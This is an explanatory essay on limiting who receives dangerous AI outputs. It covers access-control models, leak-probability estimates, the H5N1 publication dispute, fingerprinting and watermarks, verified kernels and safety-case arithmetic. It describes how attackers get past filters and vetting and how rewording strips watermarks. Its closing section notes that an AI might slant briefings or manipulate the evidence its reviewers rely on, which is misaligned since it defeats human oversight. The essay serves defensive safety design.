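Bell and LaPadula's model, from the 1970s, addresses this by giving every file and every running program a security level, such as Unclassified or Secret. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, explains its two rules. If λ(S) is the level of a program S and λ(O) the level of a file O, then

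- S may read O only if λ(S) ≥ λ(O)
- S may write to O only if λ(S) ≤ λ(O).

The first rule keeps an Unclassified program from reading Secret files. The second, called the star-property, keeps a Secret program from writing to Unclassified files. If Protocol is Secret and Notes is Unclassified, Ben's word processor has to run at Secret to open Protocol, and at that level it cannot write to Notes. The system blocks the write whatever its content, because anything a program has read could end up in anything it writes.

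Levels can also include subject categories. In Sandhu's example of a personnel database, a document that combines salary and medical information must have both labels. A report that drew on restricted answers about virology and chemistry would likewise be open only to people approved for both.

These rules fit publication badly, because a journal article moves information from a high level to a low one. Sandhu describes a possible exception that lets information move down only through a process that removes the sensitive parts. He says organisations typically handle such cases outside the normal model. Somebody still has to decide which parts are sensitive, so a provider that permits publication has to judge content again.

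### Permission from the originator

Bell and LaPadula's rules also do little to limit sharing among people at the same level. If 5,000 people have Secret clearance, the two rules alone would let Ben share Protocol with any of them. Originator control is stricter because whoever created a document decides who else may receive it, and the restriction applies to every copy. US intelligence agencies mark some documents this way, so an agency that receives one must ask the agency that wrote it before passing it to a third.

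In the access matrix, this means Ben must not gain an owner's powers over a copy just by making it. A company can enforce this rule with software that encrypts the document and contacts the originator's server each time someone tries to open it. An AI provider could deliver its most sensitive answers as encrypted documents of this kind and approve each additional reader.

This would prevent many careless disclosures, because someone who received a misdirected email couldn't open the attached file. It would also slow down ordinary work. A virologist who wanted a colleague's opinion would have to wait for permission from a provider that knows less than she does about whether the colleague needs the information.

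### Why the rules stop at the human reader

All of these systems control programs' access to files. They can block a program from opening, copying or sending a file, but once Ben has read Protocol on a screen, he remembers part of it, and the matrix does not cover his memory. He can log in the next morning at the Unclassified level and type what he remembers. The system will permit this because the program he is using then has not read anything Secret.

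Sandhu distinguishes users, who are human beings, from subjects, the programs running on their behalf. The star-property applies only to subjects. In lecture slides on the same material, Sandhu states that users must be trusted not to disclose secrets outside the computer. The rule mainly protects an honest user from a program with hidden instructions to copy the user's files. If the user is willing to share the secret, the rule only makes sharing less convenient.

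Some systems try to account for what a person already knows. Under the "Chinese Wall" policy, a consultant who has read one bank's confidential files loses access to those of competing banks. An AI provider could similarly refuse the second half of a protocol to anyone who had received the first. But the policy only limits what the consultant reads next, and he can still tell a competing bank what he learned from the first bank's files.

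### How likely a secret is to leak

A provider that cannot stop approved recipients from sharing what they read needs to estimate how often they will. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models how long a large conspiracy could stay secret. Grimes wanted to show that hoaxes such as a faked Moon landing would soon be exposed, but a provider can apply the same arithmetic to an output that many approved people have read.

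Let N be the number of people who know the secret and p the probability that any one of them reveals it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. As in the earlier estimates of misuse, the probability that at least one person does so in a year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes treats this as the expected rate of leaks per year. The probability of at least one leak in t years is then

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)).

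He estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People involved | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee experiment, which withheld syphilis treatment from patients | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
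| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest of these figures in his main results. Over ten years, the lowest and highest give very different answers:

| People who know | Chance of a leak, lowest p | Chance of a leak, highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 33% | over 99% |

Grimes corrected the formula five weeks after publication. It is valid when N is constant, but Grimes had also used it for groups that shrink as members die. For those groups, it implied that the probability of a leak having happened could fall over time, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaces the exponent with the rate added up over the whole period. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the corrected version. The correction does not change the constant-N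 figures above.

The correction matters for AI outputs because N should include everyone who has ever read the output, even those whose accounts have been closed. For example, if a company keeps 1,000 people approved but replaces 100 of them each year, 2,000 people will have read the protocol after ten years. Using the lowest p, the corrected formula then gives a leak probability of about 6% instead of 4%.

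Grimes's model also has a smaller flaw. It treats the probability of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks per year, so that average can never exceed one. Even if a billion people knew a secret, the model would give it a 37% chance of surviving the first year. The error is slight for the smaller groups here. Letting the rate grow in proportion to the number of people would raise the 33% figure to only about 34%.

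The estimates of p are a more serious weakness. They come from three secrets that came out, and the sample could not include secrets that are still kept, so the true probability may be lower. Grimes accepts that this bias is possible but thinks his other choices more than compensate for it. For instance, he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff, though far fewer probably knew about PRISM, and a smaller N would have given a higher p.

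The people who exposed these three secrets also wanted to stop something they considered wrong, a motive that a virologist with a legitimate protocol doesn't have. Exposure also differs from delivery to an attacker, because a newspaper can reveal that a dangerous protocol exists without printing the steps, and someone can sell the steps to a single buyer without the public ever finding out. The model also leaves out theft by outsiders and legitimate publication.

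The percentages are therefore too uncertain to use in a safety argument. The relationship between risk and N is more useful. Whatever p is, cutting the number of readers from 1,000 to 100 reduces the expected number of leaks by about 90%. Grimes likewise thinks that conspiracies that stay secret probably do so because few people know about them, rather than because their members are unusually discreet.

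### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

US government advisers once tried to limit who could read the details of two scientific papers. Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each led a team that altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. Scientists often use ferrets to study how influenza spreads among humans. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites 577 laboratory-confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. Some scientists thought these figures overstated the danger because mild infections went uncounted. The virus did not spread readily from person to person, and people feared that the papers would help someone make it do so.

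The teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, reviewed them. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board voted unanimously in December 2011 against publishing either paper in full and recommended that the journals remove the information needed to repeat the experiments. The plan was also to give certain authorised researchers all the details, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that the board's chair said the intention was not to keep information from people with a legitimate need to know.

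This was a joint rule, as described earlier, because the public would get one version and approved scientists another. But the board could only advise and had no legal authority over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* says there was also no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after scientists had submitted them to a journal.

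The plan lasted about three months. *One Study, Two Paths* recounts that a February 2012 meeting at World Health Organization headquarters led 22 scientists and public-health officials from 11 countries to sign a letter calling for full publication. A few days later, the US government asked the board to look at revised manuscripts, which had more detail on how easily the altered viruses spread. The board reversed its decision and recommended publishing both papers in full. *Nature* published Kawaoka's on 2 May.

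The board's consensus was that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. One of its members, Ken Berns, gave a second reason in *One Study, Two Paths*, which was that there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to those who needed them and no agency was willing to take on the task. If he is right, selective access failed partly because nobody would run it. But Berns was speaking for himself, and the two reasons are hard to separate, because a board that considered the papers fairly safe would have had little reason to insist on a new distribution system.

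An AI provider already has much of what the board lacked: accounts, a way to verify their owners and a means of sending different answers to different people. But approved recipients may still need to share what they receive. One argument for sharing the bird flu results was that they could help people monitor wild and farmed birds for dangerous mutations. A laboratory that learned which mutations to look for would have to tell the staff who test the birds, and might have to explain to officials why a flock should be killed.

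### Marked copies and collusion

A provider that cannot stop recipients from sharing outputs can still try to identify who shared them. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, give the example of a film distributor who sends advance copies to reviewers. The distributor makes tiny changes to certain scenes so that each copy contains a different sequence of 0s and 1s. If a copy appears online, the distributor reads the sequence and looks up which reviewer received that copy.

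This is easy to do for a lone leaker, but reviewers can cooperate. By comparing their copies, they can find the scenes that differ and assemble a new version from pieces of each. Suppose three reviewers have these codes:

- A: 0011
- B: 0101
- C: 1001

The distributor finds a copy with the code 0001. A and B could have made it, since their codes agree only on the first and last digits, which left them free to choose the middle two. A and C could also have made it, and so could B and C. No reviewer belongs to all three pairs, so anyone the distributor accuses might be innocent.

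Longer codes do not eliminate the problem. For any three codes made of 0s and 1s, colluders can take the majority digit at each position, and any two of the three holders could have produced the result. *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010) credits Boneh and Shaw with proving that no such code can trace colluders with zero risk of error. A distributor can make the risk small by choosing the codes at random and keeping some of the random choices secret.

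Gábor Tardos published an efficient way to do this in 2003. In a common version of his scheme:

1. For each position i, the distributor secretly draws a number qᵢ between 0 and 1, with values near the ends most likely.
2. Each holder's copy gets a 1 at that position with probability qᵢ, and otherwise a 0.
3. When a copy leaks, the distributor gives every holder a score. Sharing a rare digit with the leaked copy adds a lot, and lacking it subtracts a little.
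4. The distributor accuses anyone whose total exceeds a threshold.

For example, if qᵢ is 1% and the leaked copy has a 1, a holder who also has a 1 gains about 9.95 points, while a holder with a 0 loses about 0.10. An innocent holder's expected score is zero, because 0.01 × 9.95 and 0.99 × 0.10 are equal apart from rounding. Colluders can build the leaked copy only from digits they have, so over many positions at least one of them should get a high score.

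Tardos showed that a code of length 100c² ln(n/ε) is enough, where n is the number of holders, c is the largest number of colluders the code must withstand, and ε is the permitted probability of error. Doubling c therefore quadruples the length. According to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), the length of Boneh and Shaw's earlier codes grew with the fourth power of c, and Tardos proved that the length must grow at least as fast as c².

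With 1,000 holders and an error probability of one in 1,000, a code needs about 5,500 digits to withstand two colluders and about 138,000 to withstand ten. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) reports that later improvements reduced the factor of 100 in the code length to about 5.35 for large groups of colluders. At that value, withstanding ten colluders would take about 7,400 digits, which would fit in a film but not in a two-page protocol.

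### Watermarks that identify the user

A language model often has several equally good choices for the next word, such as "overcast" or "grey". A watermark uses a secret key to make these choices, which leaves a pattern that readers don't notice but anyone with the key can detect. To identify a user, the provider also has to encode an account number in the pattern. Cohen and colleagues use a pair of keys for each binary digit, one to write a 0 and the other to write a 1. Ten digits can number 1,000 users, and 32 can number more than four billion.

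A provider could trace a leaked answer this way without having kept the text. It would need only the keys and a list of account numbers. This could partly make up for providers keeping logs for only a short time, and it would work even for a customer with zero data retention.

Recent methods fit an account number into quite short passages. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a match rate of 89.8% for 32-digit messages in 200 tokens (words and word fragments), compared with 20.8% for an earlier method, BiMark. After an attack that replaced 10% of the text, the match rate for 16-digit messages was 86.0% with WeaveMark and 30.7% with BiMark.

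Users who collude by combining their outputs are harder to trace. Cohen and colleagues prove that their scheme can identify at least one member of such a group, but the text it needs grows roughly with the square of the group's size. At WeaveMark's density of 32 digits per 200 tokens, a 7,400-digit code would need about 46,000 tokens, the length of a short book. User-specific watermarks therefore work much better against one person who copies and pastes an answer than against a group that edits its answers together.

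User-specific marks also create a privacy risk. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) warns that marks linked directly to people's identities could reveal who wrote what, and recommends encrypting or anonymising them. It also advises against treating a detected mark as the only evidence in a high-stakes case. Even a perfectly read mark identifies only an account, which someone else may have been using.

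Anthropic introduced a text watermark to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. It chose one that carries no identifying information and that nobody can trace to a person, organisation or chat, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the Mythos models among those with the watermark. If a vetted partner leaked an answer from Mythos, the watermark could therefore help show that Claude had probably written it, but not which partner had received it.

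Leaving out marks that identify the user is sensible for the general public, who have good reason not to want their names hidden in everything they write with an AI. The case for identifying marks is stronger in a restricted tier, where recipients have already given their names and usually accepted data retention. A provider could tell recipients about the mark and make accepting it a condition of access. Knowing about the mark might also deter some leaks.

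However, the most dangerous outputs may be difficult to watermark. Anthropic explains that its watermark is sparser in factual passages and code, where changing a word could make the answer wrong. For example, a changed word could stop an exploit from running or put the wrong temperature or quantity in a protocol. The text around these details can carry a watermark, but a leaker can leave that text out.

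### Rewording and speech

Rewording a text can weaken its watermark, usually without making the content less dangerous. Light editing tends to leave enough of the pattern to detect. Paraphrasing removes more, but how much depends on the method. According to Anthropic, replacing every word removes its watermark completely. *HiMark* (2026) reports an extraction accuracy of 90.01% after paraphrasing, with 32 digits in a 300-token text. If each digit had an independent 90% chance of being right, all 32 would be right about 3% of the time. An investigator could still look for the account whose number matches most closely, but would be less certain of having the right person.

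Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have proved strong limits on what watermarks can do against motivated attackers with enough resources. They argue that watermarks are still useful because even a little extra work can make misuse significantly harder. Their argument is most plausible for careless disclosure, because people who share text carelessly have no reason to disguise it and usually forward it unchanged. A deliberate leaker who knows about the mark has a reason to reword the text and time to do it.

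Speech leaves even less to trace. If a virologist explains a protocol to a friend in her own words, there may be no document to examine. A watermark would not reveal the conversation, though the provider might learn about it from the friend or from a laboratory that later repeats the work.

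## Combining recipient control and content control in a safety argument

A safety argument uses evidence and stated assumptions to make a structured case that a system's risk stays below a set limit. Engineers usually call it a safety case. It can include both proofs and estimates. For example, a provider can prove some facts about how a protocol reached a virologist, but it can only estimate how likely she is to describe it to a friend.

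*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, divides safety cases about misuse into two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks a dangerous capability. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has the capability but argues that safeguards prevent its misuse. Recipient control belongs in a control case, since a developer has little reason to vet users of a model that could not help an attacker.

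### What engineers can prove about delivery

A verifier can prove that a short program forwards outputs only to accounts on the approved list, but this proof does little to restrict who receives outputs if they can leave the computer without going through that program.

The operating system has to close those other routes, and work on a kernel called seL4 shows that engineers can prove an operating system does this. A kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls how programs use memory and communicate. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues present a machine-checked proof about the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. An engineer divides the computer into partitions and writes a policy stating which partitions may send information to which. The proof shows that programs cannot violate this policy through the channels the proof covers. It holds even if all the programs are malicious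 and cooperate, and the attacker knows the code and configuration of the whole system.

An AI provider could use a kernel like this as follows:

1. The model runs in one partition, a "gate" program in another, and the network connection in another.
2. The policy lets the model send to the gate and the gate send to the network. It does not let the model send to the network directly.
3. The gate looks up the account for each output and forwards the output only if the account is on the list.

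The kernel's proof would cover step 2. The gate would need its own proof for step 3, which should be much easier because the gate does so little.

Murray and colleagues assume that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the computer are all correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later described another proof, which shows that the kernel's binary code, the code the processor runs, correctly implements the C code. That reduces the need to trust the compiler but not the hardware. The information-flow proof also leaves out timing. A malicious program could signal a 0 with a short pause and a 1 with a longer one, and anyone who could observe the pauses could read the message without being on the list.

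The proof applies to a physically secured machine with one processor, whose devices must not access memory directly. Large AI models run on many chips that depend on such access, so installing seL4 throughout a data centre would not give a provider the same guarantee. The provider could instead put the gate on a small separate machine and route every output through it. Inspectors would then have to check that outputs cannot leave the building through any other cable.

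This kind of assurance takes a lot of work. An earlier proof that seL4's code matches its specification took about 25 person-years, and Murray and colleagues built on it. They call their own proof strong evidence about the kernel's security, but not a guarantee of security in general. In practice, it lets evaluators concentrate on checking the proof's assumptions.

### Readers as an assumption

The proof covers an output only until it reaches an approved account. The safety argument therefore needs an assumption about what readers do with the output, and an estimate of how often that assumption fails.

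Let d be the probability that delivery goes wrong during a year, N the number of people who can read the outputs, and r the highest probability that any one of them misuses an output or passes it to someone who does. Then the probability of harm by these routes is at most

d + N × r.

This bound holds even if the failures are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. If d is one in a million, N is 50 and r is one in 10,000, the bound is about 0.5%, and almost all of that comes from the readers. Halving the number of readers would therefore roughly halve the bound, while reducing d to zero with a perfect proof of delivery would barely change it.

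Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model in a guaranteed safe system to include all potential effects that are relevant to the specification. If the specification covers harm that happens through people, a model that ends at the gate does not meet this requirement. Adding r includes the readers in the model, but its value cannot be derived from a theorem about software. The lowest and highest leak rates that Grimes estimated from exposed secrets differ by a factor of 60, so the provider should publish r and show how the conclusion changes if r is wrong. In this example, a value ten times as high would raise the bound to 5%.

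### Three ways to combine vetting with a filter

A provider can combine recipient control with content control in three main ways:

- **Both checks.** Only vetted users have access, and a filter also examines their outputs.
- **Replacement.** Only vetted users have access, and no filter examines what they receive.
- **Split check.** Vetted users face a looser filter or none, and everyone else faces the strict one.

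We can compare them by extending the earlier vetting example with illustrative figures. In this version, 100 malicious users each make one attempt to get a dangerous output. Vetting would approve five of these users, and the filter misses 1% of attempts. For now, we assume that the two checks fail independently and that vetted users in the split check face no filter.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected successes |
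|---|---|---|
| Filter alone, open to everyone | 100 × 1% | 1 |
| Replacement | 5 × 100% | 5 |
| Both checks | 5 × 1% | 0.05 |
| Split check | 5 × 100% + 95 × 1% | 5.95 |

Using both checks is by far the safest option, but it doesn't help a vaccine researcher whose work the filter keeps blocking. The split check is meant to help her, but it is the least safe of the four options because an attacker who fails vetting can still try to get past the public filter.

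Anthropic uses a split check for its Fable and Mythos models in which vetted users still face some safeguards, which is safer than removing the filter for them. If the looser filter in the example missed 10% of attempts by vetted attackers, the expected number of successes would fall from 5.95 to 1.45.

### When vetting can replace a filter

The risk of a split check depends heavily on how many attackers apply for vetting. If k of them apply, vetting approves a share v, and the filter misses a share q of attempts by the public and q′ by vetted users, then compared with the filter alone, the split check adds

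k × v × (q′ − q)

expected successes. With 100 malicious applicants and no filter for vetted users, this is 100 × 0.05 × 0.99, or 4.95. If only one of the 100 attackers applies, it is about 0.05, and the total is about 1.05. Replacing the filter with vetting for approved users would then cost very little safety, provided the harm is one that the provider could tolerate once in a while. If a single success could start a pandemic, even the filter alone would be unacceptable.

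It would be risky to assume that few attackers will apply for vetting. In the example, an attacker who uses only the public service has a 1% chance of success. If he first applies for vetting and falls back on the public service when refused, his chance is 5.95%. The incentive to apply grows as the public filter improves. If the filter missed only 0.1% of attempts, applying would raise his chance from 0.1% to about 5.1%. Some attackers would still be unwilling to give their names, but even if few applied while the public filter was weak, a provider should not infer that few will apply once it improves.

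The comparison also changes if attackers can keep trying. Suppose each of the 100 attackers makes 50 independent attempts to get past the filter but can apply for vetting only once. About 39 or 40 would then succeed against the filter alone, still only five against vetting alone, and about two against both. In this example, the filter becomes the weaker check at the sixth attempt.

Identity checks help a provider keep out people it has banned, which limits the number of attempts to get past a filter. The checks can therefore make the filter more effective, even if the provider learns nothing from them about anyone's intentions.

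### Why failure rates do not simply multiply

The figure of 0.05 for both checks assumes that attackers who pass vetting are no better than the others at defeating the filter. The correct calculation is

P(passes vetting and defeats filter) = P(passes vetting) × P(defeats filter, given that he passed vetting).

If the five attackers who pass vetting defeat the filter 20% of the time, the expected number of successes is 5 × 0.2, or 1, which is 20 times the earlier figure and the same as with the filter alone. If the filter misses only 1% of attempts across all 100 attackers, these five account for all its expected failures, and the 95 people whom vetting turned away would never have defeated it.

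The recipient check and the content check cannot both fail more often than the better one fails alone, so that check's failure rate is the worst case for the combination. A provider with no evidence about whether the two checks' failures are related should therefore claim only the protection of its better check.

Dalrymple and colleagues include the independence condition in their discussion of fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to calculate how component failures combine. If two redundant components each fail with probability at most 1/n, and their failures are independent, both fail with probability at most 1/n². For n = 100, that is one in 10,000. Without independence, the probability that both fail could be as high as one in 100. One of their examples is a self-driving car that detects objects with several kinds of sensor.

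Vetting and filtering also examine different evidence, which makes their failures more plausibly independent than those of two filters trained on the same data. But an attacker can prepare for both checks, and several things could make them fail together:

- A state weapons programme can supply genuine credentials as well as specialists who know how to disguise a request.
- The real research project that gets an application approved can also make a harmful question look like ordinary work.
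- One engineer at the provider may be able to add an account to the list and switch off the filter.

The provider can measure the dependence by giving skilled testers approved accounts and asking them to defeat the filter. By the earlier rule of thumb, 300 independent attempts without a success would support a miss rate of no more than 1%. About 15 such attempts would rule out the 20% in the example. The result would apply only to attackers no more capable than the testers.

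Without such a test, a general statement about the filter's strength is hard to use. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic describes breaking the models' cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That could describe a filter that fails once in 1,000 attempts or once in a million, and an auditor cannot tell from it how the filter performs against attackers who could also pass vetting.

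### Measuring safeguards by the time they cost attackers

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a complete argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer wants to show that the assistant's expected contribution to large-scale harm stays below a threshold. The assistant could help with one dangerous activity, and the argument covers novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

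Most of the safeguards are content controls. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, pays people who report ways around the safeguards, and updates the model and filters every 24 hours. The developer also checks users' identities so that someone who loses an account can't easily open another.

Clymer and colleagues measure these safeguards by the time they cost an attacker:

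1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know.
2. A red team, paid to break the safeguards, tries to get answers. The developer records how many useful answers each member gets and how long it takes.
3. The developer adds time for account bans.
4. An "uplift model" converts the total delay into an estimate of risk.

Step 3 accounts for the identity checks. Banning the testers would interrupt their search for weaknesses, so the developer lets them continue but tells them when they would have lost an account. A separate team estimates how long it takes to replace an account by trying to get round the identity checks. Experts then adjust the estimate for methods that the team cannot legally try, such as using a stolen identity.

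This method accounts for part of the dependence between safeguards, because it records each tester's own number of bans instead of an average, and testers who are skilled at avoiding suspicion trigger few bans. But the estimate of the time to replace each account comes from different people, so the total may be too high for an attacker who is good at both disguising requests and obtaining identities.

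In the uplift model, a is the expected number of misuse attempts, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the probability that an attempt lasting time t succeeds. The risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R once with the safeguarded assistant and once with no assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

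For illustration, suppose that novices make 20 attempts a year, and each attempt requires 300 answers, which takes 30 days at ten a day. Half of the novices would persist that long, and those would have a 5% chance of success. Without safeguards, the assistant would lead to 20 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.5 expected successes a year. If safeguards add 60 days and only 10% of novices would persist for 90, the figure falls to 0.1. If 0.04 successes a year would be expected with no assistant, the safeguarded assistant adds 0.06.

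The developer keeps testing after release and commits to correcting any dangerous weakness within a month, if necessary by restricting access. In an example simulation, someone discovers a method that defeats all the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, so a month is short enough. Clymer and colleagues say the one-month deadline is arbitrary and that the appropriate deadline depends on how quickly an attacker could cause harm.

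The argument is much weaker for an approved expert than for a novice. A virologist may need only a few answers, and a safeguard that adds an hour to each will hardly delay her. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is difficult to justify when a few requests could lead to significant harm, or when harm could follow too quickly for the developer to respond. They also call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

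The example also barely covers insiders at the developer. Its claim that the safeguards will remain in place rests on the developer's commitments and a judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to remove them. A provider relying on this claim would also need evidence about its own engineers, such as records showing that no one person can disable a safeguard.

### Trusted users in company and EU frameworks

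AI companies have considered how vetting recipients might make up for weaker content controls. Anthropic (2026) still publishes an October 2024 plan under which it would assess a partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of the partner's project. The vetting would serve as a "compensating control" when the partner needed different safeguards.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect from May 2025, included a requirement for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had to set criteria for giving trusted users a version with reduced safeguards and show that other controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance". The suggested controls included vetting, secure access, monitoring, retained logs and incident response plans.

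This is a sensible test for a split check, but it can be applied to each route separately or to the total risk. Suppose vetting approves 5% of malicious applicants, and monitoring stops 80% of those before they get what they want. An attacker then has a 1% chance of succeeding through the vetted route, the same as through the public filter. But if 100 attackers try the vetted route and those who fail vetting then use the public one, the expected total is 1 + 0.95, or 1.95 successes, almost twice as many as with the filter alone. A developer should therefore compare the total risk with and without the vetted route.

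Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In version 3.0, the company's plan still includes access controls for trusted users exempt from its classifiers, but it no longer explicitly requires equivalent assurance. Anthropic explained that it had found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and preferred to specify what a developer should be able to argue. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

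A good argument of this kind would also have to cover trusted users, so the new version could be as demanding as the old one. But outsiders can no longer ask Anthropic to meet a specific test for trusted users. Much now depends on the risk reports Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months, and on whether independent reviewers see the parts it withholds. The policy requires external review only when a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions.

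OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also includes trust-based access among the illustrative safeguards in an appendix. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, describes the suggested safeguards against misuse as reasonable but the level of assurance required as very unclear. Unless that level is specified, two reviewers could agree on all the facts about a vetting programme and still disagree about whether it is sufficient.

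OpenAI combines vetting with other safeguards. Its *Cybersecurity Action Plan* describes graduated tiers of access based on trust, the user's mission and the defensive benefit, with more permissive models that keep some protections against misuse. *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for its cybersecurity programme, says that the extra information it collects is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". OpenAI relies on its existing cyber safeguards to reduce the remaining risk. This is more realistic than claiming that recipient control is enough on its own, but the form does not estimate how much risk remains.

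The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers staged access, in which a provider opens a model to a limited group before a wider one. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the code and with California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Releasing a model in stages gives the provider time to find faults while few people can exploit them, but success at one stage is weak evidence about the next. If 50 vetted organisations use a model for three months without misusing it, the provider learns something about those organisations but very little about how the public filter will perform against a million unvetted users.

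### A model argument for a vetted tier

In the following illustrative argument, a provider wants to give vetted virologists a looser biology filter than the public has. It sets a limit of 0.01 on the expected number of times a year that an attacker obtains a restricted protocol because this tier exists.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery to unlisted accounts adds at most 0.0001 | A proof about the gate, inspection of the hardware and network | The hardware works, and no insider tampers with the list |
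| Vetting approves at most 0.02 attackers a year | About 300 undercover applications, all refused, for a pass rate of at most 1% | No more than two attackers apply each year, and the testers are as capable as they are |
| An approved attacker defeats the looser filter at most 20% of the time | Repeated tests by experts with approved accounts | Their skills and requests resemble those of a real attacker |
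| Each of 300 readers has at most a one in 100,000 chance a year of passing a protocol to an attacker | Inspections of partner organisations, reports of past leaks | Undetected leaks are no more common than the provider estimates |

Approved attackers contribute 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.004. Onward sharing contributes 300 × 0.00001, or 0.003. With the 0.0001 for delivery, the total is 0.0071, which is below the limit. The calculation does not assume that vetting and the filter fail independently, because the 20% applies specifically to attackers who have passed vetting.

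The argument depends most on the assumptions that are hardest to test. If 20 attackers applied each year instead of two, their contribution would be 0.04, four times the entire limit. If the true rate of onward sharing were 60 times the estimate, leaks would contribute 0.18. To stay within the limit at that leak rate, the provider would have to either cut the number of readers from 300 to nine, with the other figures unchanged, or keep the most dangerous protocols out of the tier and give the 300 virologists access to everything else.

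The provider should decide in advance what would make it withdraw access. In this case, reasonable conditions would be:

- If an undercover applicant gets in, the provider stops admitting new users and reviews everyone it approved by the same route.
- If testers defeat the looser filter more than 20% of the time, approved users go back to the public filter until engineers fix it.
- If a restricted protocol appears outside the tier, the provider suspends the organisations that received it while it investigates.
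- If an organisation refuses an inspection or cannot produce its logs, it loses access.
- If the provider upgrades the model, nobody gets the looser filter for the new version until experts have repeated the tests.

Someone outside the company should check that the provider enforces these conditions, since suspending a large customer costs it money. Withdrawing access also prevents only future outputs. The month that Clymer and colleagues allow for a response may be adequate when an attack takes many requests over a long period, but it is useless once an attacker has a complete two-page protocol. For such an output, the provider has to make its safety argument before delivery.

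### Mistake and influence among vetted readers

The 0.01 limit covers only misuse. An honest virologist can follow a wrong instruction, and a filter for dangerous biology may not detect the error, just as a filter for poisons may let through a tenfold overdose of an ordinary drug. A provider that loosens its misuse filter for vetted readers should keep a separate check for errors.

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 AI treatment plans, ten of which contain a serious dosing error. If pharmacists miss 10% of serious errors, one will reach a patient on average. If a separate program also compares each dose with a reference table and misses 5% of errors, the expected number falls to 0.05, provided the two checks fail independently. They may not if the drug is new, because the pharmacist may have no experience of the right dose and the table may have no entry, so both would miss the same error.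 In that case, the hospital could require a specialist to work out the dose from the trial data before seeing the AI's answer.

Influence is harder to include because nobody has a good estimate of how often AI advice distorts the judgement of professionals who rely on it. Company frameworks also give it little attention. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework, a change thezvi strongly objected to in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI explained the removal partly by saying that it prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views. That rule applies to users who want to manipulate others, so it would not protect a laboratory director whose own opinions shift as she reads slanted briefings.

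A content check could compare the briefings with the laboratory's records and flag a pattern of omissions, such as repeatedly leaving out accidents that the safety committee prevented. It would have to examine months of briefings together, since each might be accurate on its own. The laboratory could also require someone who does not read the briefings to review any decision to weaken a safety measure. That reviewer should work from the original records, because a summary by the same AI could have the same slant.

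The people who assess the safety argument need similar protection. In its recommendations for models that could automate much of AI research, Anthropic warns that AI systems might produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be capable of manipulating the evidence. A model that summarises its own test results for the provider's reviewers could influence them, even though they are vetted, and they decide whether everyone else gets access. At least some reviewers should examine the raw results themselves.
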